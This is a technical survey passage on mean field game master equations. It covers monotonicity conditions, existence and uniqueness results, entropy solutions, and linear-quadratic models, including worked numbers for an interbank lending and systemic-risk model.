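Gangbo, Mészáros and colleagues (2021) explain in *Mean Field Games Master Equations with Non-separable Hamiltonians and Displacement Monotonicity* that neither displacement monotonicity nor the Lasry-Lions condition implies the other. Displacement monotonicity requires $G$ to be convex in $x$. The final cost $\cos x$, which doesn't depend on the population, satisfies the Lasry-Lions condition but is not convex, so it is not displacement monotone. Adding a large enough multiple of $|x|^2$ makes any $G$ with bounded second derivatives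 displacement monotone, but doesn't change whether $G$ satisfies the Lasry-Lions condition, because terms that don't depend on $m$ cancel there.

### Why the characteristics cannot cross

Suppose that $(u^1,m^1)$ and $(u^2,m^2)$ solve the mean-field system from the same initial distribution. Lasry and Lions's uniqueness proof follows the quantity

$$I(t)=\int(u^1-u^2)\,d(m^1-m^2).$$

Differentiate it, insert the equations for $u$ and $m$, and integrate by parts. The noise terms cancel, and

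$$\frac{dI}{dt}=-\int\big(F(x,m^1)-F(x,m^2)\big)d(m^1-m^2)-\int E_{12}\,dm^1-\int E_{21}\,dm^2,$$

$$E_{12}=H(x,Du^2)-H(x,Du^1)-D_pH(x,Du^1)\cdot(Du^2-Du^1).$$

$E_{12}$ is the height of $H$ above its tangent, which is nonnegative because $H$ is convex in $p$, and $E_{21}$ is the same quantity with the two solutions exchanged. If $F$ is monotone, $I$ cannot increase. But $I$ is zero at the start and nonnegative at time $T$ because $G$ is monotone, so it is zero throughout. $E_{12}$ and $E_{21}$ are then zero wherever there are players. If $H$ is strictly convex, the two gradients agree there, and the two populations move in the same way.

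The argument for displacement monotonicity follows individual players instead. Take $H=\tfrac12|p|^2$ for simplicity, and give each player the same starting point and the same shocks in both equilibria. Let $X^1$ and $X^2$ be the player's positions, and let $P^i=Du^i(t,X^i)$ be the marginal values. Then

$$\frac{d}{dt}\mathbb E\big[(P^1-P^2)\cdot(X^1-X^2)\big]=-\mathbb E|P^1-P^2|^2-\mathbb E\big[(D_xF(X^1,m^1)-D_xF(X^2,m^2))\cdot(X^1-X^2)\big].$$

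The expectation on the left starts at zero, cannot increase, and ends at or above zero. Therefore $P^1=P^2$. The optimal velocity is $-P$, so the paths coincide.

In the example, suppose two equilibria have final averages that differ by $\delta$. Every player's final position then differs by $\delta$, and the marginal values differ by $(1-s)\delta$ throughout. The identity becomes $(1-s)\delta^2=-r(1-s)^2\delta^2$, or

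$$(1-s)\big[1+(1-s)r\big]\delta^2=0 .$$

If $s<1$, this forces $\delta=0$. If $s=1$, the marginal values are equal, so the velocities are equal and again $\delta=0$. If $s>1$, a nonzero $\delta$ is possible only at $r=1/(s-1)$, the horizon at which $U$ breaks down.

The same calculations work for two populations that start from different distributions. They then imply that $U(t,\cdot,\cdot)$ inherits the monotonicity of $G$ at every earlier time. Gangbo and colleagues make this the first step of their existence proof. Monotonicity of $U$ bounds how fast it can change with $m$, however long the horizon, and this is the bound they need to join solutions over short intervals. In the example, the derivative of $D_xU$ in $M$ is

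$$-\frac{s}{(1+r)\,[1+(1-s)r]},$$

which stays bounded for $s\le1$ and becomes infinite at the breakdown for $s>1$.

### Existence theorems

Over a short horizon, smooth data are enough for a solution to exist, because players have little time to react to each other. In *Well-posedness of Mean Field Games Master Equations Involving Non-separable Local Hamiltonians*, Ambrose and Mészáros (2021) prove existence and uniqueness without assuming convexity or monotonicity. Their Hamiltonian may depend on the density of players at a player's own position, so moving can be harder in a crowd. They assume periodic states, idiosyncratic noise, a final cost that smooths out irregularities in the distribution, and a population with a smooth density. How short the horizon must be depends on the data and on a bound on the density.

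Existence for every horizon requires further assumptions. The theorem of Cardaliaguet and colleagues relies on idiosyncratic noise because Lasry-Lions monotonicity restricts how costs depend on the population, which does not ensure that an individual player's value function is smooth. Without noise, if the final cost is $\cos x$, a player at the origin with more than one unit of time left has two equally good directions, and the value function has a kink there. Chassagneux and colleagues therefore combine Lasry-Lions monotonicity with either noise or convex costs. Displacement monotonicity includes convexity, so it also works without noise.

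Both theorems based on the Lasry-Lions condition assume a separable Hamiltonian, $H(x,p)-F(x,m)$, in which the population does not affect the cost of moving. Gangbo and colleagues removed this assumption for displacement monotone games. Let $\xi$ be the state of a random player, $\eta$ any small displacement of that player, and $(\tilde\xi,\tilde\eta)$ an independent copy, with $\tilde{\mathbb E}$ averaging over the copy only. Their condition on $H(x,m,p)$ is

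$$\mathbb E\Big[\eta\cdot D^2_{xx}H\,\eta+\eta\cdot\tilde{\mathbb E}[D_xD_mH\,\tilde\eta]+\tfrac14\Big|(D^2_{pp}H)^{-1/2}\,\tilde{\mathbb E}[D_pD_mH\,\tilde\eta]\Big|^2\Big]\le0 .$$

The derivatives are taken at $p=\varphi(\xi)$, and the inequality must hold for every suitable function $\varphi$ because the true gradient $D_xU$ is not known in advance. The last term accounts for the population's effect on velocities. It vanishes for a separable Hamiltonian whose first part depends only on $p$, and the condition is then that $F$ is displacement monotone.

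Suppose the average position $\bar m$ affects every player's drift, so that $dX=(a+b\bar m)\,dt$ plus noise, and the running cost includes $\tfrac12cx^2$. Then $H=\tfrac12p^2-b\bar m\,p-\tfrac12cx^2$, and the left-hand side of the condition is $-c\,\mathbb E[\eta^2]+\tfrac14b^2(\mathbb E\eta)^2$. The condition holds exactly when $c\ge b^2/4$, so a stronger effect of the average position requires a larger penalty for distance from the origin. The existence theorem covers common noise of any strength, but it assumes idiosyncratic noise, strict convexity of $H$ in $p$, and smooth data with bounds on their derivatives.

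Gangbo and colleagues had no counterpart to the Lasry-Lions condition when $H$ is not separable. Results from 2026 supply one and also cover games of controls. *The global well-posedness for master equations of mean field games of controls* states both conditions as integral inequalities and shows that $U$ satisfies each one whenever the data do. According to Jackson and Mészáros, the paper's theorem still assumes that the players' simultaneous choice of actions depends smoothly on the distribution. They derive this smoothness from the running and final costs and obtain a unique classical solution for every horizon under either condition, provided there is idiosyncratic noise.

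They also treat semi-monotone data, which violate displacement monotonicity by at most a constant times $\mathbb E|X-Y|^2$. For such data, the solution exists for a time that depends on the constant. In the example with $s>1$, the constant is $s-1$ and the solution exists until exactly time $1/(s-1)$.

Other extensions change the state space or the noise. Jiang, Wei and Yang (2024), in *Wellposedness of the Master Equation for Mean Field Games*, let the noise in one direction vanish along a line and use the Lasry-Lions condition. Gangbo, Munoz and colleagues (2026), in *Master equations with an individual noise on finite state graphs*, study players who move between the nodes of a network. The equation degenerates when a node is empty, but they prove that a node that starts with players never empties in finite time, so the equation needs no boundary condition. Uniqueness again comes from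 Lasry-Lions monotonicity.

### Uniqueness without either condition

Monotonicity is sufficient for uniqueness but not necessary. *On Some Mean Field Games and Master Equations* (Graber and Mészáros, 2022) considers games without noise in which the population matters only at the end, through a single number $\sigma$. If players expect $\sigma$, their best responses produce a number $\Sigma(\sigma)$, so an equilibrium is a fixed point of $\Sigma$. There is exactly one if the slope of $\Sigma$ stays below a constant smaller than 1, and with smooth data the master equation then has a classical solution.

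In the example, $\sigma$ is the final average and the slope is $rs/(1+r)$. The slope is below 1 exactly when $r(s-1)<1$, so this test gives the true breakdown horizon. The test also covers games that may fail both monotonicity conditions, such as one with final cost $\tfrac12x^2\,g(\sigma)$, where $g$ is positive and increasing and $\sigma$ is the average of $\arctan(y^2)$. In that game, if players expect a more dispersed population, they all move closer to the origin, so the slope is negative and therefore below 1.

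Graber and Mészáros add that a slope above a constant greater than 1 would work equally well. But the slope cannot stay above such a constant over a whole horizon, because it is zero when no time is left.

Mou and Zhang (2022), in *Mean Field Game Master Equations with Anti-monotonicity Conditions*, start from a similar observation. A decreasing function has one fixed point, but so does a function whose slope is always at least $1+\varepsilon$. Their condition on the final cost reverses the usual inequality:

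$$\mathbb E\Big[\lambda_0\,\eta\cdot D^2_{xx}G\,\eta+\lambda_1\,\eta\cdot\tilde{\mathbb E}[D_xD_mG\,\tilde\eta]+|D^2_{xx}G\,\eta|^2+\lambda_2\big|\tilde{\mathbb E}[D_xD_mG\,\tilde\eta]\big|^2-\lambda_3|\eta|^2\Big]\le0,$$

with $\lambda_0,\lambda_2>0$ and $\lambda_3\ge0$. A large $\lambda_3$ makes this easy to satisfy, and the final cost in the example then passes for every $s$. The demanding assumptions are on $H$. Both $D^2_{xp}H$ and $D^2_{xx}H$ must be bounded below by positive constants, and $D^2_{xp}H$ must be large compared with $D^2_{pp}H$ and with the population's influence on $H$. The example has $H=\tfrac12p^2$, which fails.

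A positive $D^2_{xp}H$ means that something pulls players back towards the origin whatever they choose. Adding such a pull to the example, so that $dX=(a-cX)\,dt$, changes the condition for a smooth solution from $(s-1)r<1$ to

$$(s-1)\,\frac{1-e^{-2cr}}{2c}<1 .$$

This holds for every horizon if $s\le1+2c$. The modified example has $D^2_{xx}H=0$, so Mou and Zhang's theorem still doesn't cover it. But the calculation shows that a strong pull helps because early choices then have little effect on final positions, which limits how far players can follow each other.

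### Shocks and the choice of an equilibrium

When $s>1$, the example breaks down at every $M\neq0$ at once, because the attraction of the average grows without limit. Adding common noise does not prevent this, because the expected final average must still satisfy the same linear equation. If the incentive is bounded, solutions can continue past the breakdown, but they have jumps.

Graber and Mészáros study such games. Suppose the final cost is $x\,g(\bar m_T)$, so that players pay a charge $g$ per unit of final position, and let $\sigma$ be the charge they expect. Everyone moves at velocity $-\sigma$, wherever they are. The final average is $M-r\sigma$, and in equilibrium

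$$\sigma=g(M-r\sigma).$$

A smooth solution $\sigma(r,M)$ of this equation satisfies

$$\partial_r\sigma+\partial_M\big(\tfrac12\sigma^2\big)=0,\qquad \sigma(0,M)=g(M).$$

This is Burgers' equation, the standard example of a scalar conservation law. The player's value is $U=\sigma x-\tfrac12r\sigma^2$. The master equation, which is posed on the space of distributions, has been reduced to an equation in two real variables.

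For example, $g(y)=-\tanh y$ rewards players for ending on the same side as the average. The characteristics $M=y-r\tanh y$ begin to cross at $r=1$. With two units of time left and $M=0$, there are three equilibria: nobody moves, everyone moves 1.915 to the right, or everyone moves 1.915 to the left.

After characteristics cross, the solution of a conservation law can continue if it is allowed to have a jump, called a shock. Many discontinuous functions satisfy the equation in integrated form, so an additional rule, the entropy condition, is needed to select one. For Burgers' equation, it allows a jump only where characteristics run into it from both sides. Here the selected solution has a shock at $M=0$ for all $r>1$. With two units of time left, $\sigma$ jumps there from $0.958$ to $-0.958$, so if the average is slightly to one side of zero, everyone goes to that side.

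Graber and Mészáros prove that the entropy solution gives an equilibrium for almost every $M$ when $g$ is smooth and Lipschitz and the players' speed is a strictly increasing function of $\sigma$. If $g$ is also bounded, the solutions with common noise converge to the entropy solution as the strength of the noise tends to zero. The noise adds the term $\varepsilon\,\partial^2_{MM}\sigma$ to the right-hand side, which smooths the shock.

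Finite games can make the same selection. Alekos Cecchin, Paolo Dai Pra, Markus Fischer and Guglielmo Pelino studied a game with two states, $-1$ and $+1$, in which switching at rate $a$ costs $\tfrac12a^2$ per unit of time and the final cost is $-x\bar m_T$. Players therefore want to end up with the majority. Let $z$ be the value at $-1$ minus the value at $+1$. Subtracting the two master equations gives

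$$\partial_rz+\partial_M\big(\tfrac12M\,z|z|-\tfrac12z^2\big)=0,\qquad z(0,M)=2M .$$

The characteristics first cross at $r=\tfrac12$. Starting from an even split with one unit of time left, the game has three equilibria. In one, nobody switches. In the other two, the final average is $0.618$ or $-0.618$, so 81% of the players end up in the same state.

Graber and Mészáros recount that the values in the $N$-player game converge to the entropy solution, and that its equilibria select one equilibrium of the mean-field game. An initial majority, however small, determines which one. If the game starts exactly on the shock, they expect the limit to be a random choice between the two extreme equilibria.

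The entropy solution is not always an equilibrium, though. Graber and Mészáros give two simple counterexamples with a discontinuous $g$:

- Let the charge be 0 if the final average is negative and 1 if it is positive, and let $0<M<r$. If players expect no charge, they stay, and the charge is 1. If they expect a charge of 1, they all move left by $r$, and the charge is 0. The game has no equilibrium, yet the entropy solution exists and equals $M/r$.
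- Let $\sigma$ be $-1$ or $+1$ according to the sign of the final average, and let players pay $\sigma^2$ per unit of position. Everyone moves left by $r$ in either case, so there is one equilibrium. For $r/4<M<r$ the equilibrium has $\sigma=-1$, but the entropy solution is $\sqrt{M/r}$.

Failure can also occur with continuous data if the speed is not a monotone function of $\sigma$. These failures arise because equilibria correspond to characteristics that reach back to the final condition, and an entropy solution can contain regions where no such characteristic arrives. Its values in those regions do not come from any equilibrium.

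These reductions need special cost functions. For potential games, which correspond to a planner's problem, Cecchin and Delarue define entropy solutions on the full space of distributions over a torus and prove uniqueness. Their equation is a modified master equation, because differentiating the planner's equation adds a correction term. Iseri and Zhang work with the set of values from all equilibria instead of selecting one equilibrium. This set satisfies its own dynamic programming principle and is the limit of the corresponding sets for games with finitely many players.

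### Weak solutions for data that are not smooth

A game can have a unique equilibrium even though its master equation has no classical solution, if its costs are not differentiable in $m$. Several weaker definitions of a solution cover this case, but they require monotonicity, so they do not extend the example's solution beyond its breakdown.

Bertucci's monotone solutions remove the derivative in $m$ by means of an optimality condition. With finitely many states, $U(m)$ is a vector with one value per state. Fix a vector $V$ and a distribution $\nu$, and find a distribution $m$ that minimises $(U(m)-V)\cdot(m-\nu)$. If $U$ is differentiable and the minimum is in the interior, then for each state $j$

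$$\sum_k\frac{\partial U_k}{\partial m_j}(m)\,(m_k-\nu_k)=V_j-U_j(m),$$

up to a constant that drops out because the shares add up to 1. Multiplying the master equation by $m-\nu$ produces exactly the sum on the left, which one can replace by the right-hand side. A monotone solution has to satisfy the resulting inequality at every such minimum, and the inequality makes sense even if $U$ is only continuous. Uniqueness follows from comparing two solutions through the same kind of product as in Lasry and Lions's argument.

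Bertucci's version for continuous states applies only to games with idiosyncratic noise and no common noise. Cardaliaguet and Panagiotis Souganidis treat games with common noise but no idiosyncratic noise, where players' value functions can have kinks. They replace distributions with random variables, as in Lions's lifting, and also assume Lasry-Lions monotonicity.

Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Master Equations for Mean Field Game of Controls*, compare monotone solutions with four other definitions:

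- Weak solutions satisfy the mean-field system after integration by parts against smooth test functions.
- Good solutions are limits of classical solutions for smoothed data.
- Weak viscosity solutions use the viscosity theory for the backward equation in the mean-field system.
- Lipschitz solutions are fixed points of a linear problem. One puts a candidate $U$ into the players' velocities, solves the resulting linear transport equation, and requires the answer to be $U$ again.

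If either monotonicity condition holds and the costs are Lipschitz in the distribution, a unique weak solution exists for every horizon, even if the idiosyncratic noise vanishes. Under suitable assumptions, all five definitions give the same function, but the proof covers monotone solutions only when the noise is entirely common.

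## Linear dynamics and quadratic costs

In any game with linear dynamics and quadratic costs where the population matters only through its mean, $U$ is a quadratic function of the player's own state and that mean for as long as a solution exists. The emissions game and the game that breaks down for $s>1$ are both examples. The master equation for such games reduces to a few ordinary differential equations, which Bensoussan and colleagues derive for states of any finite dimension. These equations have an explicit solution in the model of lending between banks in *Mean Field Games and Systemic Risk* (Carmona, Fouque and Sun, 2013).

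### A quadratic guess

Let a player's state follow

$$dX_t=(AX_t+\bar A\,\bar m_t+\alpha_t)\,dt+\sigma_1\,dB_t+\sigma_0\,dW_t,$$

where $B$ is the player's own noise, $W$ is the common noise, and $A$, $\bar A$, $\sigma_1$ and $\sigma_0$ are matrices. The running cost is

$$\tfrac12\Big[\alpha^\top R\,\alpha+x^\top Qx+(x-S\bar m)^\top\bar Q\,(x-S\bar m)\Big].$$

The final cost has the same form without the control term, with matrices $Q_T$, $\bar Q_T$ and $S_T$. Like $s$ in the earlier example, the matrix $S$ multiplies the mean $\bar m$ to give the point $S\bar m$ that players want to be near.

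Bensoussan and colleagues look for a solution of the form

$$U(t,x,m)=\tfrac12x^\top P(t)x+x^\top\Sigma(t)\bar m+\tfrac12\bar m^\top\Gamma(t)\bar m+\mu(t).$$

The guess works because the master equation turns it into terms of the same four kinds:

- The gradient $D_xU=Px+\Sigma\bar m$ is linear, so the optimal control $\alpha^*=-R^{-1}(Px+\Sigma\bar m)$ is linear too. The Hamiltonian is then quadratic in $x$ and $\bar m$.
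- The Lions derivative $D_mU=\Sigma^\top x+\Gamma\bar m$ is the same at every $y$, so the transport term is its product with the population's average velocity. The average of a linear function is its value at the mean. The average velocity is therefore $M\bar m$, where $M=A+\bar A-R^{-1}(P+\Sigma)$.
- All second derivatives are constant in $x$ and $m$, so the noise contributes only to $\mu$.

The equation must hold for every $x$ and $\bar m$, so the coefficients of each kind of term must separately sum to zero.

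### Four equations, one after another

This gives four equations, each of which contains only its own unknown and those before it:

$$\begin{aligned}
&P'+PA+A^\top P-PR^{-1}P+Q+\bar Q=0,\\
&\Sigma'+\Sigma(A+\bar A-R^{-1}P)+(A^\top-PR^{-1})\Sigma-\Sigma R^{-1}\Sigma+P\bar A-\bar QS=0,\\
&\Gamma'+\Gamma M+M^\top\Gamma-\Sigma^\top R^{-1}\Sigma+\Sigma^\top\bar A+\bar A^\top\Sigma+S^\top\bar QS=0,\\
&\mu'+\tfrac12\mathrm{Tr}\big(\sigma_1\sigma_1^\top P\big)+\tfrac12\mathrm{Tr}\big(\sigma_0\sigma_0^\top(P+2\Sigma+\Gamma)\big)=0.
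\end{aligned}$$

The values at time $T$ are $Q_T+\bar Q_T$, $-\bar Q_TS_T$, $S_T^\top\bar Q_TS_T$ and $0$. In three dimensions the system has 22 ordinary differential equations, which a computer solves in a fraction of a second. Bensoussan and colleagues omit the transposes on $\Sigma$ in the third equation. The transposes matter in a game because $\Sigma$ is generally not symmetric there. The planner's $\Sigma$ is symmetric, since the planner's $U$ is a derivative in $m$.

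The equations for $P$ and $\Sigma$ are Riccati equations. They are quadratic in their unknowns, so their solutions can become infinite in finite time. The equations for $\Gamma$ and $\mu$ are linear in their unknowns, so $\Gamma$ and $\mu$ exist for as long as $P$ and $\Sigma$ do.

$P$ never blows up under the usual convexity assumptions, which are that $R$ is positive definite and that $Q+\bar Q$ and $Q_T+\bar Q_T$ are positive semidefinite. In that case, $\tfrac12x^\top Px$ is the lowest cost in the control problem a player would face without noise if the mean stayed at zero. That cost is at least zero and at most the cost of never using the control, which is finite for every horizon. Without convexity, $P$ can blow up. For example, if a player on a line with $R=1$ and $A=0$ received a reward of $\tfrac12\omega^2x^2$ per unit of time, $P$ would be $-\omega\tan(\omega\tau)$ with $\tau$ units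 of time left, and it would fall to minus infinity as $\tau$ approached $\pi/(2\omega)$.

The equation for $\Sigma$ is the dangerous one. Its behaviour is easier to see after adding the first two equations, which gives an equation for $K=P+\Sigma$:

$$K'+K(A+\bar A)+A^\top K-KR^{-1}K+Q+\bar Q(I-S)=0,\qquad K(T)=Q_T+\bar Q_T(I-S_T).$$

The vector $K\bar m$ is the marginal cost $D_xU$ of a player at the mean. In one dimension, $K$ exists for every horizon if $Q+\bar Q(1-S)$ and $K(T)$ are nonnegative. These quantities can be negative if players want to be well beyond the mean, which is why the earlier example breaks down for $s>1$.

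For the planner, $(I-S)^\top\bar Q(I-S)$ replaces $\bar Q(I-S)$, the final value changes in the same way, and $(A+\bar A)^\top$ replaces $A^\top$. If $Q$, $\bar Q$ and their final counterparts have no negative eigenvalues, the planner's $K$ again comes from an ordinary control problem with nonnegative costs, so $K$ cannot blow up. The game can therefore lack an equilibrium even when a planner with the same preferences has an optimal policy.

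The costs can also include linear terms, such as the damage $k\bar m$ in the emissions game. $U$ then gains a term linear in $x$ and another linear in $\bar m$. Their coefficients solve linear equations once $P$, $\Sigma$ and $\Gamma$ are known.

### Lending between banks

In the model of Carmona and colleagues, the state $X_{i,t}$ is the logarithm of bank $i$'s monetary reserves, and $\bar X_t$ is the average over all $N$ banks, including bank $i$. The state follows

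$$dX_{i,t}=\big[a(\bar X_t-X_{i,t})+\alpha_{i,t}\big]dt+\sigma\Big(\sqrt{1-\rho^2}\,dB^i_t+\rho\,dW_t\Big).$$

Banks lend to each other at a fixed rate $a\ge0$, which pulls their reserves together. Each bank also chooses a rate $\alpha_i$ at which it borrows from a central bank, or lends to it if $\alpha_i$ is negative. The parameter $\rho$ sets how much of the noise is common to all banks, without changing the total variance.

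The running cost of a bank with reserves $x$ is

$$\tfrac12\alpha^2-q\,\alpha(\bar X-x)+\tfrac{\varepsilon}{2}(\bar X-x)^2,$$

and the final cost is $\tfrac c2(\bar X_T-x)^2$. The second term rewards banks for borrowing when their reserves are below average and lending when they are above. A regulator can set $q$, and a large $q$ corresponds to low fees. Completing the square turns the running cost into

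$$\tfrac12\big(\alpha-q(\bar X-x)\big)^2+\tfrac12(\varepsilon-q^2)(\bar X-x)^2,$$

which is convex if $q^2\le\varepsilon$. Carmona and colleagues assume this.

The $N$-player game has an exact solution in which every bank's value depends only on its gap from the average:

$$v^{N,i}(t,\boldsymbol x)=\frac{h_N(t)}2(\bar x-x_i)^2+k_N(t),\qquad \alpha_i=\Big[q+\Big(1-\frac1N\Big)h_N\Big](\bar x-x_i).$$

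Substituting this into the Nash system leaves two equations:

$$\begin{aligned}h_N'&=2(a+q)h_N+\Big(1-\frac1{N^2}\Big)h_N^2-(\varepsilon-q^2),&h_N(T)&=c,\\k_N'&=-\tfrac12\sigma^2(1-\rho^2)\Big(1-\frac1N\Big)h_N,&k_N(T)&=0.\end{aligned}$$

The powers of $1/N$ come from each bank's weight in the average. If a bank's reserves rise by one unit, the average rises by $1/N$, so the gap changes by only $1-1/N$. This factor reduces the bank's response. The response closes the gap, which contributes $2(1-\tfrac1N)h_N^2$ to the equation for $h_N$, and the cost of the response contributes $-(1-\tfrac1N)^2h_N^2$. The terms of order $1/N$ cancel, leaving $(1-\tfrac1{N^2})h_N^2$.

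Carmona and colleagues also solve for the open-loop equilibrium. Its Riccati equation has $1-\tfrac1N$ in place of $1-\tfrac1{N^2}$, so banks respond slightly more strongly to a gap than in the feedback equilibrium above. In the feedback equilibrium, a bank that moves away from the average also shifts the average, and the other banks move toward the new average. This closes a little of the gap, so the first bank has less incentive to act.

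### The limit and its master equation

As $N$ tends to infinity, the solution becomes

$$U(t,x,m)=\frac{h(t)}2(x-\bar m)^2+k(t),$$

$$h'=2(a+q)h+h^2-(\varepsilon-q^2),\qquad k'=-\tfrac12\sigma^2(1-\rho^2)h,$$

with $h(T)=c$ and $k(T)=0$. In the general notation, $P=\Gamma=h$ and $\Sigma=-h$. The dangerous coefficient $K=P+\Sigma$ is zero at all times, because a bank at the average has no reason to move.

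Both functions have explicit formulas. Let $\tau=T-t$ be the time left and $\kappa=\sqrt{(a+q)^2+\varepsilon-q^2}$, and define

$$w(\tau)=e^{-(a+q)\tau}\Big[\cosh\kappa\tau+\frac{a+q+c}{\kappa}\sinh\kappa\tau\Big].$$

Then $h=w'(\tau)/w(\tau)$ and $k=\tfrac12\sigma^2(1-\rho^2)\log w(\tau)$. Since $w$ is always positive, $h$ stays finite for every horizon. When much time is left, $h$ is close to the constant $\kappa-(a+q)$.

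Carmona and Delarue use this model to show what a master equation looks like. Because $U$ depends on $m$ only through $\bar m$, they treat it as a function $V(t,x,\bar m)$ of three real variables and obtain

$$\begin{aligned}&\partial_tV+(a+q)(\bar m-x)\,\partial_xV+\tfrac12(\varepsilon-q^2)(\bar m-x)^2-\tfrac12(\partial_xV)^2\\&\quad+\tfrac{\sigma^2}2\partial^2_{xx}V+\tfrac{\sigma^2\rho^2}2\partial^2_{\bar m\bar m}V+\sigma^2\rho^2\,\partial^2_{x\bar m}V=0,\end{aligned}$$

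together with the side condition $\int\partial_xV(t,x,\bar m)\,dm(x)=0$. The side condition says that the banks' chosen rates average to zero. It removes the transport term, which is $\partial_{\bar m}V$ times the average velocity. A function that solves the displayed equation but violates the condition does not solve the game.

Substituting $V=\tfrac h2(x-\bar m)^2+k$ gives the following terms.

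| Term | Multiple of $(x-\bar m)^2$ | Constant |
|---|---|---|
| $\partial_tV$ | $\tfrac12h'$ | $k'$ |
| $(a+q)(\bar m-x)\,\partial_xV$ | $-(a+q)h$ | $0$ |
| $\tfrac12(\varepsilon-q^2)(\bar m-x)^2$ | $\tfrac12(\varepsilon-q^2)$ | $0$ |
| $-\tfrac12(\partial_xV)^2$ | $-\tfrac12h^2$ | $0$ |
| $\tfrac{\sigma^2}2\partial^2_{xx}V$ | $0$ | $\tfrac12\sigma^2h$ |
| $\tfrac{\sigma^2\rho^2}2\partial^2_{\bar m\bar m}V$ | $0$ | $\tfrac12\sigma^2\rho^2h$ |
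| $\sigma^2\rho^2\,\partial^2_{x\bar m}V$ | $0$ | $-\sigma^2\rho^2h$ |

The middle column sums to zero by the equation for $h$. The constants sum to $k'+\tfrac12\sigma^2(1-\rho^2)h$, which is zero by the equation for $k$. The side condition also holds, because $\partial_xV=h(x-\bar m)$ and the deviations $x-\bar m$ average to zero.

### A numerical case

Take $a=1$, $q=0$, $\varepsilon=3$, $c=0$, $\sigma=1$, $\rho=0.5$ and a horizon of 1. Then $\kappa=2$ and

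$$h=\frac{3(e^{4\tau}-1)}{3e^{4\tau}+1}.$$

At time zero, $h\approx0.976$ and $k\approx0.269$. A bank one unit away from the mean therefore has an expected cost of $0.488+0.269\approx0.757$. If it never used the central bank and relied only on the fixed lending rate $a$, its expected cost would be about $0.968$.

The table compares this limit with finite numbers of banks. The response is the rate at which a bank borrows per unit of gap, and the last column gives the expected cost for a bank one unit from the average.

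| Banks | $h_N$ | Response | $k_N$ | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.9778 | 0.880 | 0.243 | 0.732 |
| 100 | 0.9757 | 0.966 | 0.267 | 0.755 |
| Limit | 0.9757 | 0.976 | 0.269 | 0.757 |

With ten banks, $h_N$ is within about 0.2% of its limit, but the response is 10% weaker than in the limit. The cost differs from its limit by about 0.026 for ten banks and 0.003 for a hundred, so it converges at rate $1/N$. The convergence theorem of Cardaliaguet and colleagues gives the same rate, although its assumptions exclude a quadratic Hamiltonian.

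### What common noise changes

The equation for $h$ does not contain $\rho$, so a bank uses the same rule whether or not the shocks are common to all banks. As in every game of the general form above, noise of constant size affects only the constant term, which here is $k$.

As in the earlier squared-gap example, common shocks cancel out of the gap between a bank and the average. So $k$ depends only on the idiosyncratic noise, which shrinks as $\rho$ grows. In the numerical case, $k$ falls from 0.359 at $\rho=0$ to 0.269 at $\rho=0.5$ and zero at $\rho=1$.

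Common noise matters a great deal for the banking system as a whole. The banks' borrowing and lending always add up to zero, so the central bank acts as a clearing house. It raises the rate at which reserves flow between banks from $a$ to $a+q+(1-\tfrac1N)h_N$, but the average follows the same random path as it would without control.

In the model of Carmona and colleagues, a bank defaults when its reserves reach a level $D<0$, and a systemic event occurs when the average of all banks' reserves reaches $D$. In the limit of infinitely many banks, only the common noise moves the average. If the average starts at zero, the probability of a systemic event by time $T$ is $2\Phi\big(D/(\sigma|\rho|\sqrt T)\big)$, where $\Phi$ is the standard normal distribution function. For $D=-0.7$, $\sigma=T=1$ and $\rho=0.5$, this is 16%. With independent shocks, the probability is about 3% for ten banks and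 falls exponentially as the number of banks grows.

More lending makes isolated defaults rarer because it keeps banks close to the average. If the average falls to the default level, nearly all of them default together. In simulations with a high lending rate and independent shocks, most runs had no defaults, but in a few almost every bank defaulted.

### Other noise, delays and infinite dimensions

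The method still works under several changes to the dynamics. Si and Shi (2025), in *General Linear-Quadratic Mean Field Stochastic Differential Game with Common Noise*, let the size of the shocks depend linearly on the state, the control and the average state. Coupled Riccati equations still give the strategies, but the second-derivative terms become quadratic in the state, so the noise now affects how players respond. They get the same strategies by taking the limit of the $N$-player equilibrium as by finding a fixed point in the infinite population. *Mean-field games with rough common noise* (2026) replaces the common Brownian motion with more general irregular paths and again arrives at a symmetric Riccati equation followed by a linear one.

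Delays are harder to include. In *Systemic Risk and Stochastic Games with Delay* (Carmona, Fouque and colleagues, 2016), banks repay their debts after a delay, so past borrowing affects today's reserves. Predicting a bank's future reserves therefore requires its recent borrowing history as well as its current reserves. That history is a function of time, so the state is infinite-dimensional.

Ghilli and Ricciardi (2026), in *Linear Quadratic Mean Field Games and Master Equations in Hilbert Spaces*, extend the quadratic solution to such states, with common noise and with general linear and mixed terms in the costs. The matrices become operators. The main complication is that $A$ is often unbounded, like the operation of taking a derivative, so products such as $PA$ may not make sense. Ghilli and Ricciardi therefore work with integrated equations, which contain only the bounded operators $e^{tA}$.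 The one for $P$ is

$$P(t)=e^{(T-t)A^*}P(T)\,e^{(T-t)A}+\int_t^Te^{(s-t)A^*}\big(Q+\bar Q-PR^{-1}P\big)e^{(s-t)A}\,ds,$$

where $A^*$, the adjoint, is the counterpart of the transpose.

They prove that a unique solution exists for every horizon if the quadratic costs in the player's own state are convex and the equation for $K$ falls into one of three classes:

1. The equation is symmetric, and its source term and final value are nonnegative. If the costs contain no product of the control and the mean, these sign conditions are the same as displacement monotonicity. Otherwise they are weaker.
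2. The equation is not symmetric, but its final value is strictly positive, its coefficients satisfy a further inequality, and the uncontrolled dynamics can also run backward in time. Finite-dimensional dynamics always can, but those of the delayed lending model cannot.
3. The source term and the final value are zero, so $K=0$. The interbank model belongs here.

These solutions need not be differentiable in the classical sense, so it is not obvious that $U$ is still the value of the game. Ghilli and Ricciardi prove that it is by approximating $A$ with bounded operators, for which the classical calculation works, and passing to the limit.

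### Where the method stops

The quadratic solution no longer holds if the control is bounded. Suppose that, in the numerical case, no bank may borrow or lend at a rate above 1. The unconstrained rule would exceed this limit for any bank more than about 1.02 units from the mean. Suppose also that 90% of banks are one unit below the mean and 10% are nine units above it. Their rates would average zero under the unconstrained rule. If every bank follows that rule up to the limit, the average rate is $0.9\times0.976-0.1\times1\approx0.78$, so the mean rises. The motion of the mean now depends on the shape of the whole distribution, so $U$ must depend on it too. Even banks close to the mean are affected, since a shock could push them to the limit later.

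With a higher-degree cost such as $(x-\bar m)^4$, no polynomial $U$ solves the equation. The cost requires a term of degree four in $U$. The gradient of that term has degree three, and the Hamiltonian squares the gradient, which produces a term of degree six. Adding a term of degree six to $U$ to cancel it produces one of degree ten, and so on.

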